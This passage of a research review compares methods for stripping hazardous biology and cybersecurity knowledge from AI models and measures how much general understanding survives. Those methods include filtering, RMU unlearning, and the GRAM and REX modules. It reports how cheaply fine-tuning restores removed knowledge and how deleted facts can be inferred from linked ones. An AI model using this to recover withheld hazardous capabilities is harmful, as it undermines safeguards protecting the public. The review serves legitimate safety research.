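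These models are tiny by current standards, and too weak for a test like WMDP to be informative. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, which only indirectly indicates whether a model can answer a question or help with a task. Spanish is unusually easy to separate because it has its own vocabulary. The Wikipedia experiment is closer to the real problem, but the label "biology" covers everything from the history of the field to its methods.

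### GRAM and a choice of configurations

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), adds one small module per subject to each feed-forward block. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both the general block and the virology module, and the module always learns from the text. On some general text, a randomly chosen module is also active, so the model learns to work with or without it.

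Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the work, describes the general weights as frozen while the model trains on dual-use text. In the main experiment, however, the general weights still learned from about half of the batches of such text. This improves the model's grasp of the subject when the module is present, but it also leaves more of the subject in the model after the module is deleted.

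The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject's module can be on or off, so one training run can produce 16 configurations. Most results are averages over five of them, the general model alone and the general model with each module on its own. Training five separately filtered models would have taken five times as much compute.

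Roland and colleagues measured how well models predicted the next word and converted the result into a "compute ratio". To score a model on virology, they found the point in an ordinary model's training when the ordinary model predicted virology text as well as the scored model did. A ratio of 1 means the scored model did as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means it did as well as the ordinary model after 60% of its training.

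In a preliminary test on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one topic it was meant to lose, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. These scores are high for a deleted topic, but a model can predict most words in any story from its general knowledge of English, so it is hard to tell from them how much knowledge of the topic remains.

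With the four realistic subjects, GRAM again came close to filtering. It did much better than filtering when the team labelled only half of the training text. The average ratio on removed subjects was then 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, which had to treat all unlabelled text as harmless. Like SGTM, GRAM seems to put what it learns from unlabelled text on a subject into the module that already handles that subject.

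The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models got larger, they fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects but stayed close to it on general text. The team ran each of the two largest sizes only once, and GRAM's score on the virology it was meant to keep was anomalous at 5 billion.

Training a general model and then adding a small fine-tuned attachment for each subject is simpler than GRAM and matched it in most of these tests. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together and when labels were missing.

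Roland and colleagues ran a mild test of durability, retraining each model on about half a million tokens from the removed subject, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did, and an unlearning method mostly failed. Roland and colleagues say that a better-resourced attacker should expect to recover at least some of the removed knowledge.

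Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will. If it did, it could serve trusted biologists and the public from one model and withhold the virology module from the public. Today it serves both groups the same weights with different safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model could delete the modules before publication. But the virology module in this experiment was trained on research papers, which contain explanations as well as methods, so deleting it removes knowledge about the topic along with operational knowledge. Anthropic also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

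### REX and models that already exist

SGTM and GRAM have to be applied from the start of a model's training. REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), which Jin and colleagues compared with nine unlearning methods, works on a model that has already been trained. It needs a model with experts, such as gpt-oss-120b, in which a component called a router chooses which experts handle each token. Qwen3.5, for example, has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight at a time.

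REX proceeds in four stages:

1. **Add experts.** The program counts how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text. It copies the eight with the largest difference in every layer and weakens the originals. An expert picked for 5% of hazardous tokens and 1% of general ones would rank above one picked for 9% and 8%.
2. **Relocate the knowledge.** In further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the old ones. Extra penalties teach the router to send each kind of text to the right group. The old experts get no more practice with the hazardous material, so their hold on it fades.
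3. **Remove and clean.** The developer takes out the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to what is left.
4. **Fine-tune and deliver.** The developer puts the new experts back, fine-tunes the complete model, and takes them out again before publishing it.

The table gives the WMDP biology scores for the three models that Jin and colleagues tested.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
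|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Without the new experts | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Without the new experts, after RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts, which the developer then removes | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

Removing the experts lowered Qwen3.5's score by 20.3 points, and RMU lowered it by another 30.5. More than half of the drop therefore came from RMU, a method known mainly to suppress knowledge. The experts do hold something specific, though, since Intern-S2's biology score stayed at about 79% when the team removed the same number of ordinary experts at random.

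Fine-tuning raised the published version of Qwen3.5 only from 32.4% to 42.8%, while a model treated with RMU alone returned to 78.3%. Intern-S2 was less resistant, rising from 29.6% to 55.0%, possibly because less of its knowledge had moved into the experts. Putting the experts back into the cleaned model, before any fine-tuning, restored Qwen3.5 to 80.8% but Intern-S2 only to 61.9%. Intern-S2's missing knowledge may have been suppressed in the old weights, where fine-tuning could revive it.

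The last row of the table matters most for an open-weight model. The better results depend on the new experts being present during fine-tuning to absorb whatever the model relearns, and someone who downloads the published model does not have them. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned without the experts, Qwen3.5 returned to 63.0% and Intern-S2 to 64.6%. These scores are still well below those after RMU alone, but the rebound is much larger than with the experts present.

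These figures also come from fine-tuning on general text, as a harmless user might do. Training on biology would presumably restore more. REX's effect lasted better in computer security, where Qwen3.5 scored 28.2% before fine-tuning and 27.3% after, or 35.9% if it was fine-tuned without the experts. All these scores come from multiple-choice questions.

### A filter that was cheap to reverse

The results of filtering are less encouraging in a study of protein language models. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in its chain. The models learn to fill in hidden letters in these strings, and researchers use them to predict a protein's shape or the effects of a mutation. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already leave viral data out of training as a precaution.

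Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested that precaution in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study involving the UK AI Security Institute. They trained ESM-2-type models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on a full protein database and on filtered versions of it. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries.

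Filtering mainly weakened the models on viral proteins. One test measured how well the models' rankings of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. Filtering lowered the largest model's average correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed it for other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models' scores improved 36% as much as the unfiltered models' scores on viral proteins and 99% as much on other proteins.

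The damage was uneven, though. About three quarters of the loss in predicting hidden letters came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. On the mutation test, performance on some other families barely fell, perhaps because the unfiltered model was already poor at them or because what the model learned from other proteins was enough.

Training the models on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. This cost $47 to $79 in processor time for the largest model and less for the smaller ones. The data company Scale, working with SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and two universities, also found that knowledge filtered out of the training data can persist or return in Evo 2, an open model of DNA.

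### Why the results differ

The language-model studies make filtering look durable, while the protein study makes it look flimsy. They used very different tests, however:

| System | What the test measured | Training after removal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance | Multiple-choice questions on biology | 305 million tokens on the removed subject | Far slower recovery than after unlearning |
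| SGTM | Next-word prediction | 92 million tokens on the removed subject | Full recovery |
| GRAM | Next-word prediction | 0.5 million tokens on the removed subject | About as resistant as filtering |
| REX | Multiple-choice questions on biology and computer security | 250 million tokens of general text | Partial recovery in most cases |
| Protein models | Hidden letters and the effects of mutations | Up to 1.4 billion letters of the removed proteins | Nearly full recovery |

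The disagreement is partly about what to compare filtering with. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with safeguards that fail within a few hundred steps, and filtering is a large improvement on those. Maiwald and colleagues asked what an attacker would have to pay, and estimate that one run of the training used against Deep Ignorance would cost about $50. They interpret that experiment as showing recovery after up to 305 million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues emphasize how long the models resisted.

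The amounts of computation are similar too. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about 13 billion billion operations. The largest protein model needed between 14 and 24 billion billion. Filtering was therefore not obviously weaker in the protein models. Both results are consistent with a safeguard that one determined person could still undo, but with far more effort than it takes to undo unlearning.

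The remaining differences probably lie in the training data and the test. The removed proteins are in public databases, already sorted by virus, and Maiwald and colleagues did not count what it took to find them. Hazardous text is harder to gather and judge. The WMDP questions and documents were expensive to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous text to require even more expertise. Retraining the protein models also trained them in one of the skills the researchers tested, filling in letters. A language model trained on research papers has to learn facts from prose and then apply them to questions in another form, which may take longer.

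Recovery took more resources in the larger protein models, so the safeguard might become harder to reverse in much larger ones. The models also needed data from a particular viral family to become good at it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that if knowledge doesn't carry over from other families, controlling access to the data could protect a filtered model. This works best for new, unpublished data. Documents filtered out of ordinary web text are still on the web, where anyone who wants to retrain the model can collect them.

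## Whether awareness of the topic survives the removal

Filtering, unlearning and removable modules can all lower a model's score on hazardous questions. A developer who wants the model to keep a general understanding of the hazard also needs to know what the model can still explain, but the published scores give only indirect evidence of this.

Suppose two models have both unlearned kidney transplants. Each scores 27% on questions about performing the operation, close to guessing, and 84% on general medicine. The first model correctly answers 88% of questions about what the operation is for, why the body rejects a donated organ and who may donate, while the second correctly answers 30%. Only the first has kept its topic knowledge, but the two would look equally good in a study that reported only the scores on performing the operation and on general medicine.

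Most removal experiments separate one field from another, such as virology from the rest of biology, rather than two levels of detail within one field. Li and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues all tested whether a model lost hazardous knowledge and kept general knowledge. None of them kept the topic fixed and measured the model's knowledge at both levels of detail.

### What the forget and retain sets contained

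The texts that define the target limit how selective a removal method can be.

| Experiment | Text to lose | Text to keep |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | Whole research papers on hazardous topics | Wikipedia articles on many subjects |
| RMU, computer security | Passages with detailed instructions for attacks | The same Wikipedia articles |
| REX | The same papers and passages | Educational web pages |
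| Deep Ignorance | Documents with terms typical of the hazardous papers | All other documents |
| SGTM | Wikipedia's biology articles | Wikipedia's other articles |
| Token filter | Medical words and phrases | Everything else, including biology |

Only the computer-security passages were chosen mainly for their level of detail. The other experiments divided text mostly by subject.

Li and colleagues also built specialised retain sets but did not use them. For biology, they collected general biology papers and used keywords to exclude the topics of their hazardous questions. For computing, they searched for terms such as "databases", "operating systems" and "web development". Training on these sets would have protected the neighbouring fields but done little to preserve a general understanding of biological weapons or hacking.

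Li and colleagues' diagram of what a model should keep mixes knowledge about hazards with unrelated general knowledge. Its computer security example, that ransomware is a type of malware, concerns a hazard, but its biology example, that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell, does not. They also suggest that developers could safely remove the history of biological weapons programmes, because this would barely affect general biology or work on countermeasures. That may be true, but a model without this history could not easily explain why treaties ban such weapons.

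The classifier in Deep Ignorance also learned to recognise subjects more than levels of detail. O'Brien and colleagues trained it mainly to distinguish the hazardous papers from 66,360 general biology papers. To cover other kinds of writing, they had a language model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams, and gave each rewrite the same label as the original. They instructed the model labelling web pages to count borderline text as hazardous. The finished filter removed a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

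The filter removed a good deal of harmless text. Its list of suspicious terms included "virological surveillance" and "inactivated vaccine", which might appear in any account of how countries control epidemics. The removed documents that O'Brien and colleagues print include a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, an article on the deadliest viruses, and a summary of research on why mice reject transplanted windpipes. They acknowledge that the filter probably has a high rate of false alarms and call for more precise filters. The models were still trained on a huge amount of other text, so they may have lost little awareness of epidemics, but the team did not test this.

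In a side experiment, the same team came close to varying only the level of detail. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers, keeping common knowledge but replacing anything at college level or above with plausible falsehoods. They then added the rewritten papers to the last phase of a filtered model's training, hoping to make the hazardous knowledge harder to restore. This brought no clear gain over filtering alone and often raised the WMDP score. The team suspects that the extra biology text helped the model guess. They did not measure whether the model had kept the common knowledge in the papers, so the experiment does not show whether awareness of the topic survived.

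### Neighbouring subjects after unlearning

Without a direct test, the best evidence is how models score on the MMLU subjects closest to the hazard. Li and colleagues report scores on four of these subjects before and after using RMU to disrupt the models' processing of hazardous text.

| Model | College biology | Virology | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 68.1% → 63.2% | 52.4% → 25.9% | 50.0% → 49.0% | 65.0% → 45.0% |
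| Yi-34B | 88.9% → 84.0% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 82.6% → 81.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% | 64.0% → 67.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

College biology scores fell by less than five points in every model, but virology scores fell to about the level of guessing in two of the three. Many of MMLU's virology questions have wrong answers marked as right, so the scores are imprecise, but the models answered the same questions before and after the removal. Li and colleagues conclude that RMU "unlearns too much" and describe what it removed as introductory knowledge.

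Zephyr lost knowledge by subject rather than by hazard. The team did not apply RMU to chemistry, and Zephyr's score on hazardous chemistry stayed at 45.8%, while the model lost introductory virology.

The computer-security result is more informative, because that forget set contained only passages with enough detail to act on. The three models lost between 40% and 64% of their margin over guessing on the general questions, which should have been mostly unaffected if detail and general understanding were easy to separate. This is the best sign in these studies that removing detail can damage awareness. It is not a clean test, because the retain set did not specifically protect general knowledge of security, and some of the MMLU questions may themselves be technical.

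In tests on harmless subjects, the damage to related knowledge varied greatly. Li and colleagues used textbooks to make Zephyr unlearn law, and its score on international and professional law fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. Its score on jurisprudence, the theory of law, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. When they removed economics instead, the economics score fell from 60.2% to 27.3%, but the score on econometrics, the statistical branch of the subject, fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%.

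A multiple-choice score also doesn't measure whether a model can still discuss a subject. When Li and colleagues tried to force an unlearned Yi-34B to answer two hazardous questions, it produced gibberish. This was a success for security, but a model that responds to a topic this way cannot explain why the topic matters.

O'Brien and colleagues found a similar difference between filtering and circuit breaking, which also disrupts a model's internal state. Their filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when given a passage containing the answer, but with circuit breaking added, they often failed even with the passage. Evidently the filtered models could still read about the subject, and circuit breaking damaged that ability.

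### Neighbouring subjects after filtering

Filtering also seems to do less damage to neighbouring subjects, though the evidence is thinner. O'Brien and colleagues describe the effects on general abilities, including high-school and college biology, as minor. But their biology score leaves out virology and medical genetics, where a loss of awareness would be most likely to show.

The stricter filter deliberately removed medicine and chemistry, so SGTM's advantage over it in those subjects mainly reflects SGTM's narrower target. The comparison does not measure whether either model could still describe what biology is for.

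Rathi and Radford's token filter spared biology but badly damaged the models' answers to common health questions, which are closer to the contents of a patient leaflet than to a surgical protocol. This suggests that a filter aimed at a whole field can remove much of the awareness of the topic along with the operational detail.

### The subject breakdown for REX

Jin and colleagues moved hazardous biology into removable experts, deleted them and cleaned up the rest of the model with RMU. Qwen3.5's MMLU score then fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. A loss of 5.2 points looks modest, but it was far from evenly spread. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions and account for 57.1% of the decrease. The average drop within those subjects was therefore:

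drop = 5.2 × 0.571 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 20 points

The detailed results confirm this and show a similar loss in the other two models.

| Model | Ten biology and health subjects | All other subjects | Share of the MMLU decrease from the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9% → 66.9% | 81.7% → 79.0% | 57.1% |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7% → 68.2% | 84.4% → 83.2% | 75.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5% → 59.8% | 73.1% → 70.3% | 57.6% |

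Intern-S2 has the highest share because it lost less elsewhere, not because it lost much more biology. Removing hazardous computer security knowledge had a similar effect on MMLU's four computer-science subjects, which fell by 15 to 23 points. These subjects make up only 3% of the questions, so the drop barely lowered the average.

The ten subjects include health as well as biology, so the damage reached well beyond virology, but the models still scored far above chance. Qwen3.5 lost about a third of its margin over chance in these subjects, compared with 87% on the WMDP biology questions.

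Jin and colleagues also treated Intern-S2 with RMU alone, using the same settings as in the clean-up. This cut the WMDP biology score to 33.3%, not far above the 29.6% that REX achieved, and left the score on the ten subjects at 85.8%. The separation looked much better than REX's until the same general fine-tuning returned the WMDP score to 81.0%, compared with 55.0% for REX. RMU spared the neighbouring subjects more than REX did, but it had mostly suppressed the hazardous knowledge, whereas REX permanently removed more of it.

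Separate runs of RMU on all three models suggest the same trade-off, though three models are too few to establish a rule. RMU left Qwen3.5's MMLU score unchanged and lowered Intern-S2's by 0.7 points, and fine-tuning then restored most of their hazardous knowledge. RMU lowered Gemma 4's MMLU score by 4.3 points and its score on the ten subjects to 60.4%, and fine-tuning restored less of its hazardous knowledge.

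Fine-tuning the REX-treated models on text without life science restored some of their hazardous knowledge and some of their knowledge of the ten subjects. Intern-S2 recovered more of both than the other treated models, and its score in the ten subjects rose from 68.2% to 76.8%. REX may have suppressed the two kinds of knowledge together.

### The entanglement argument

Entanglement means that two bodies of knowledge depend on the same weights, so removing one damages the other. The argument that it prevents a developer from keeping awareness while removing detail has three premises:

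1. A model learns topic knowledge and operational knowledge of a field largely from the same texts.
2. It stores them largely in the same weights.
3. Changing those weights enough to remove the operational knowledge for good also damages the topic knowledge.

If all three are true, the developer has to choose between lasting removal and intact awareness.

One reply is that awareness of a topic and operational knowledge of it need not come from the same texts. People learn about transplants from newspapers, leaflets and laws that contain no surgical detail, and so can a model. A developer who labelled text more finely could keep these texts and remove the surgical protocols.

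Deep Ignorance provides some evidence that awareness of a topic can survive the removal of operational knowledge. Its weak filter kept almost half of the documents that the strong filter removed in the last phase of training. The model trained with the weak filter scored 44.8% overall on MMLU, compared with 44.9% for the unfiltered model and 43.2% for the model trained with the strong filter. On the stricter WMDP questions, the two filtered models scored 34.0% and 35.4%, so keeping the extra documents did not clearly bring back hazardous knowledge. But many of those documents were probably about unrelated subjects, so the result supports reducing false positives more than it supports separating levels of detail.

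A sentence is harder to label when it both explains a mechanism and implies a step. For example, the statement that cold slows the damage to a donated kidney also implies that the kidney should be kept cold. Even a token filter could not separate the explanation from the step.

Even if the texts that teach awareness of a topic overlap with those that teach operational knowledge, removing the operational knowledge may not require changing the weights that support awareness. Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, leaves patterns common to many texts alone and changes only what is specific to a fact. If awareness consists of broad patterns and operational knowledge consists of rare facts, such a method should leave awareness intact.

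However, topic knowledge also contains rare facts. The date of the first successful kidney transplant is as specific as the dose of a drug, so a method based only on specificity cannot separate operational facts from the rest. The developer would still have to choose which facts to remove. Sondej and Yang limited side effects by monitoring the model's error on Wikipedia text, which would reveal general damage but might miss a loss of understanding in one hazardous field.

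Larger models have more weights, so they might keep different kinds of knowledge further apart. SGTM and GRAM, which separate knowledge from the start of training, provide some evidence for this, since both separated it more cleanly as the models grew.

Larger size has not clearly helped models keep general knowledge when developers remove hazardous knowledge after training. Yi-34B lost more knowledge of virology and computer security than the smaller Zephyr-7B, although it also started with more. Each model treated with REX, at about 26 to 35 billion weights, lost at least 20 points in biology and health. Even GRAM's developers accept that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate cleanly.

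Most of these experiments cannot show whether awareness is lost because the weights are entangled or because the labels are broad, and this is the largest gap in the argument. Whole research papers contain explanations as well as methods, so a method that worked perfectly on them would remove both. The 20-point loss under REX may be partly due to what its forget set labelled for removal. Better labels would reduce that part of the loss, but they would not be enough if the weights are entangled. The computer-security result suggests that they are, but its retain set was poorly matched, so the result is not conclusive.

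Knowledge of a field's existence, history and laws probably survives removal best, because a model can learn it from many texts that contain no instructions. Knowledge of mechanism is more likely to be lost, because explanations and methods often appear together and one can imply the other. A developer might therefore preserve a model's knowledge that transplants exist and that most countries forbid the sale of kidneys, but find it harder to preserve a good explanation of organ rejection without also leaving some knowledge of how to treat it.

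### What a direct test would have to measure

A direct test would need to score topic knowledge and operational knowledge of the same field separately, before and after removal. For transplants, one set of questions would cover the purpose, history, risks and law of the operation, and the other would cover steps, quantities and troubleshooting. Questions about mechanism would need their own score, because combining them with either set could hide the most disputed part of the result.

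General facts usually appear far more often than details in a model's training data, so the model may answer questions about them more accurately at the start and lose that accuracy more slowly under any kind of damage. A gap between the two scores after removal would therefore be weak evidence of selective removal unless the researchers had compared questions that the model originally answered about equally well.

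Some of the questions needed to test this already exist. WMDP's computer-security section has 271 questions under "background knowledge" and 272 under "exploitation", the stage of an attack when someone uses a weakness to break in. Li and colleagues published only a total score for the section, so readers cannot tell whether background knowledge survived the removal better than knowledge of exploitation.

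Awareness includes being able to explain the topic, so multiple-choice scores would not be enough. Researchers would also have to judge whether the model can describe in its own words what the field is, why it matters and how governments control it, without producing gibberish or adding operational detail.

Researchers would need to repeat every measurement after ordinary fine-tuning, because both topic knowledge and operational knowledge can return. They would also need to test the model on a neighbouring field, to distinguish damage to topic knowledge from damage to the whole model. If scores on operational knowledge fell to chance and stayed there while topic knowledge held, the two would be separable in that field. If both fell together, even though the forget set contained only instructions and the retain set covered the same field in general terms, the most likely explanation would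 be entangled weights.

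## Whether the missing detail can be rebuilt from what is kept

Even if a developer removed the operational detail from a model and left its general understanding intact, the model might be able to work the detail out again. For example, a model might lose the fact that Ann is Carl's grandmother but still know that Ann is Ben's mother and that Ben is Carl's father. Anyone who gets those two facts from the model can infer the third, so deleting it does not keep it from them.

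### What it costs to remove a fact properly

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, defined a kind of removal that holds under inference. Let K be the facts a model knows and R the rules for combining them, such as "a father's mother is a grandmother". The closure of a set of facts is the set itself plus everything that follows from it by the rules. If unlearning removes the facts U, the target fact is properly gone only if:

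target ∉ closure(K − U, R)

The team calls unlearning superficial when a method removes the target fact but leaves other facts that imply it, and deep when the target can no longer be deduced from the facts that remain.

To remove the grandmother fact deeply, the developer must also remove at least one of the two parent facts. The developer can choose either, but one choice can require removing more facts than the other. Suppose the model also knows that Dora is Ben's sister and that Ann is Dora's mother. If the developer removes "Ann is Ben's mother", the model can recover it from the facts about Dora (leaving half-sisters aside), so the developer must remove one of those too. Removing "Ben is Carl's father" instead avoids this.

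To stop anyone inferring from a model's answers that surgeons chill a donated kidney, the developer would have to remove either the fact that the kidney deteriorates without a blood supply or the fact that cold slows this, both of which belong to the level of mechanism. In a hazardous field, the developer may likewise have to remove some knowledge of the topic to keep people from working out the operational detail. A stricter standard of removal takes out more of the general understanding.

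To measure how much other knowledge must be lost to remove a fact, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces. They wrote 48 rules linking the relationships and fine-tuned four models on the facts. Then they tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. Removing some of these relationships required losing more than ten facts.

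Gradient ascent could remove a target fact alone with little damage to other facts, but no method removed targets deeply without doing too much damage. Among runs that removed at least 80% of the necessary facts, the best average result preserved only 77% of all the others. In a collection of 700 facts, removing one target this way would mean losing roughly 160 others. The damage fell mostly on related knowledge. In the two larger models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

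The larger models did better than the smaller ones, though the largest had only eight billion weights.

### Linked facts about the real world

Facts rarely follow from each other as strictly as family relationships do. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how strongly the remaining facts suggest the missing one. In the paper's example, a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still retain the facts that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters.

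For each of two open models with seven or eight billion weights, the researchers chose 200 target facts that the model knew from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia. They applied five unlearning methods in several versions, then collected the facts linked to each target that the model still held, in chains of up to three steps. They gave only those facts to a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which rated from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer the target. The forgetting score is the proportion by which this rating fell after unlearning, so 1 means that the remaining facts gave o4-mini no basis for inferring the target.

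In most cases, the score was at least 20% lower when the judge considered linked facts than when the team looked only at the target, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. For example, one method scored 0.389 on the target alone and 0.244 with the linked facts. Another model became uncertain whether the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still linked the firm with Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the building's owner, so the judge could infer the connection.

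Some of the percentages exaggerate the problem because many methods had removed almost nothing. One score fell from 0.037 to just below zero, a 108% drop that means very little. Where forgetting held up under inference, it usually came with heavy damage. The method with the best result on Llama 3 still scored 0.904 with the linked facts included, but left only 17.5% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged.

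The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 of the targets. Where they disagreed, the students had often missed a chain of inference among 50 to 100 facts, or the judge had missed one with several steps.

### Cutting the cheapest set of facts

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues tried to limit the damage by choosing more carefully which supporting facts to remove. They searched a model for chains of facts that support the target. Among the sets of facts whose removal would break every chain, they chose the one with the lowest total model confidence, on the assumption that the facts a model is most confident in are the ones most worth keeping.

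In the family tree, suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 that Ben is Carl's father, 0.9 that Ann is Ben's mother, 0.5 that Ann is Dora's mother and 0.3 that Dora is Ben's sister. One chain runs from Ann to Carl through Ben, and the other runs through Dora and then Ben. Removing "Ben is Carl's father" breaks both chains and removes a fact held with confidence 0.95. Removing "Ann is Ben's mother" and "Dora is Ben's sister" also breaks both, but the confidences of the removed facts add up to 1.2. If all four supporting facts were removed, the total would be 2.65.

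The team tested this on two current open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, using 100 facts per model about the characters in the Harry Potter novels. A chain of facts scores 1 if the model gets any of them wrong after unlearning. Otherwise the score is the proportion by which the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact has fallen. The table shows the results for NPO, one of five unlearning methods in the study.

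| What the developer unlearned | Qwen3.5: chains weakened | Qwen3.5: neighbouring answers unchanged | Gemma 4: chains weakened | Gemma 4: neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The targets only | 0.794 | 88.9% | 0.568 | 89.7% |
| The targets and all supporting facts found | 0.965 | 64.7% | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| The targets and the cheapest cut | 0.926 | 77.7% | 0.700 | 90.0% |

The perfect score for Gemma 4 in the second row is worthless, because the model's answers to all the neighbouring questions had changed and its score on a reasoning test had fallen to zero. The minimum cut avoided this damage. It weakened the chains more than removing the targets alone did, but on Qwen3.5 it also changed about twice as many neighbouring answers.

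Removing the facts a model is least confident about might help preserve topic knowledge. Models are probably more confident about general facts than details, so this method would tend to remove obscure facts. But the study didn't test this, and all the facts it used were similar in kind.

The method also became less effective as the list of targets grew. The average score on Qwen3.5 was 0.991 for 50 targets, 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. This may be partly because the search finds only some of the chains. On Gemma 4 it found 1,376 valid chains, compared with 2,794 when the team searched a full reference list of facts from the novels. A hazardous field could have thousands of targets, and nobody has a complete list of the facts that support them.

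### Hints scattered through the training text

In both studies, the unlearned model only had to retain the linked facts, and the evaluators worked out what followed from them. A model might also recover a missing detail itself, by inferring it from the remaining text during training, reasoning its way to it while answering a question, or reading it in a document the user supplies.

The best-known evidence that models can infer a missing fact during training comes from Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and compass directions between known cities and five places identified only by code numbers, such as "City 50337" for Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, and the team added noise to the distances so that the model could not simply match memorised figures.

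No single example identified a city, but each city had about 5,000 examples. Afterwards the team asked the model which city each code stood for, without giving it any distances in the prompt or letting it write out its reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked to pick a common food in the hidden city, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, it gave the correct answer a probability of 57%.

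This is out-of-context reasoning, and it poses a problem for data filtering. The hidden city is like a fact that a developer has removed from the training text, and the distances are like traces of that fact that the filter missed.

The ability was unreliable, however. In another test, GPT-3.5 was given only the inputs and outputs of simple arithmetic functions. It could write down most of the functions but struggled with the more complex ones, and it did poorly when it had to identify a mixture of two unnamed functions. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety, where the inference would be much more complex and the hints would lie among irrelevant documents. Newer models may do better, since GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the team gave to both.

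*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) later suggested a simpler explanation for much of this behaviour. The team repeated several of the experiments on Gemma 3 12B and found that fine-tuning often had nearly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state. This pushed the model towards a concept it already had, such as Tokyo or caution, and the model then used what it already knew about that concept. On the city and function tasks, the behaviour appeared when the team fine-tuned a single well-chosen layer but almost vanished when they fine-tuned every layer.

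*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a related result that fits this explanation. Training a model to give 19th-century names for birds made it behave in general as if it were living in the 19th century.

If this explanation is right, scattered hints mostly help a model recognise something it has already learned. GPT-3.5 had learned about Paris before researchers gave the city a code number. A model that had never been trained on a transplant protocol might infer from such hints which familiar drug surgeons use, but would have more trouble inferring an unfamiliar dosing schedule.

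Models can sometimes infer missing numbers, though. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' tests, the model inferred that a function added 883 to its input, which was possible because every training example depended on that constant. A model trained on thousands of patient records might similarly infer a dosing rule that no document states.

### From a description to a case

Much operational judgement consists of explaining observations, such as why a transplanted kidney produces no urine. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models can do something similar with facts from their training.

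Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of how the chatbots talked. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then put sample replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. But it had done so 49% of the time with no replies, so it already favored that answer. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini failed on all three.

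The descriptions did make the behaviour easier to learn. In a second experiment, the team trained models over several rounds to use more words beginning with vowels. A GPT-4o already trained on descriptions of Axolotl reached an average of 50% after four rounds, while a GPT-4o without that training took seven. A general description left in the training text might therefore make the corresponding skill easier to teach later, although this result comes from a single invented behaviour.

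### Reasoning while answering

A model that inferred nothing during training can still combine facts when asked a question. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) distinguishes questions that a model answers by searching documents from those it has to answer from what it learned in training. To answer "Who is Carl's grandmother?" from its own knowledge, a model has to recall who Carl's father is and then who that man's mother is.

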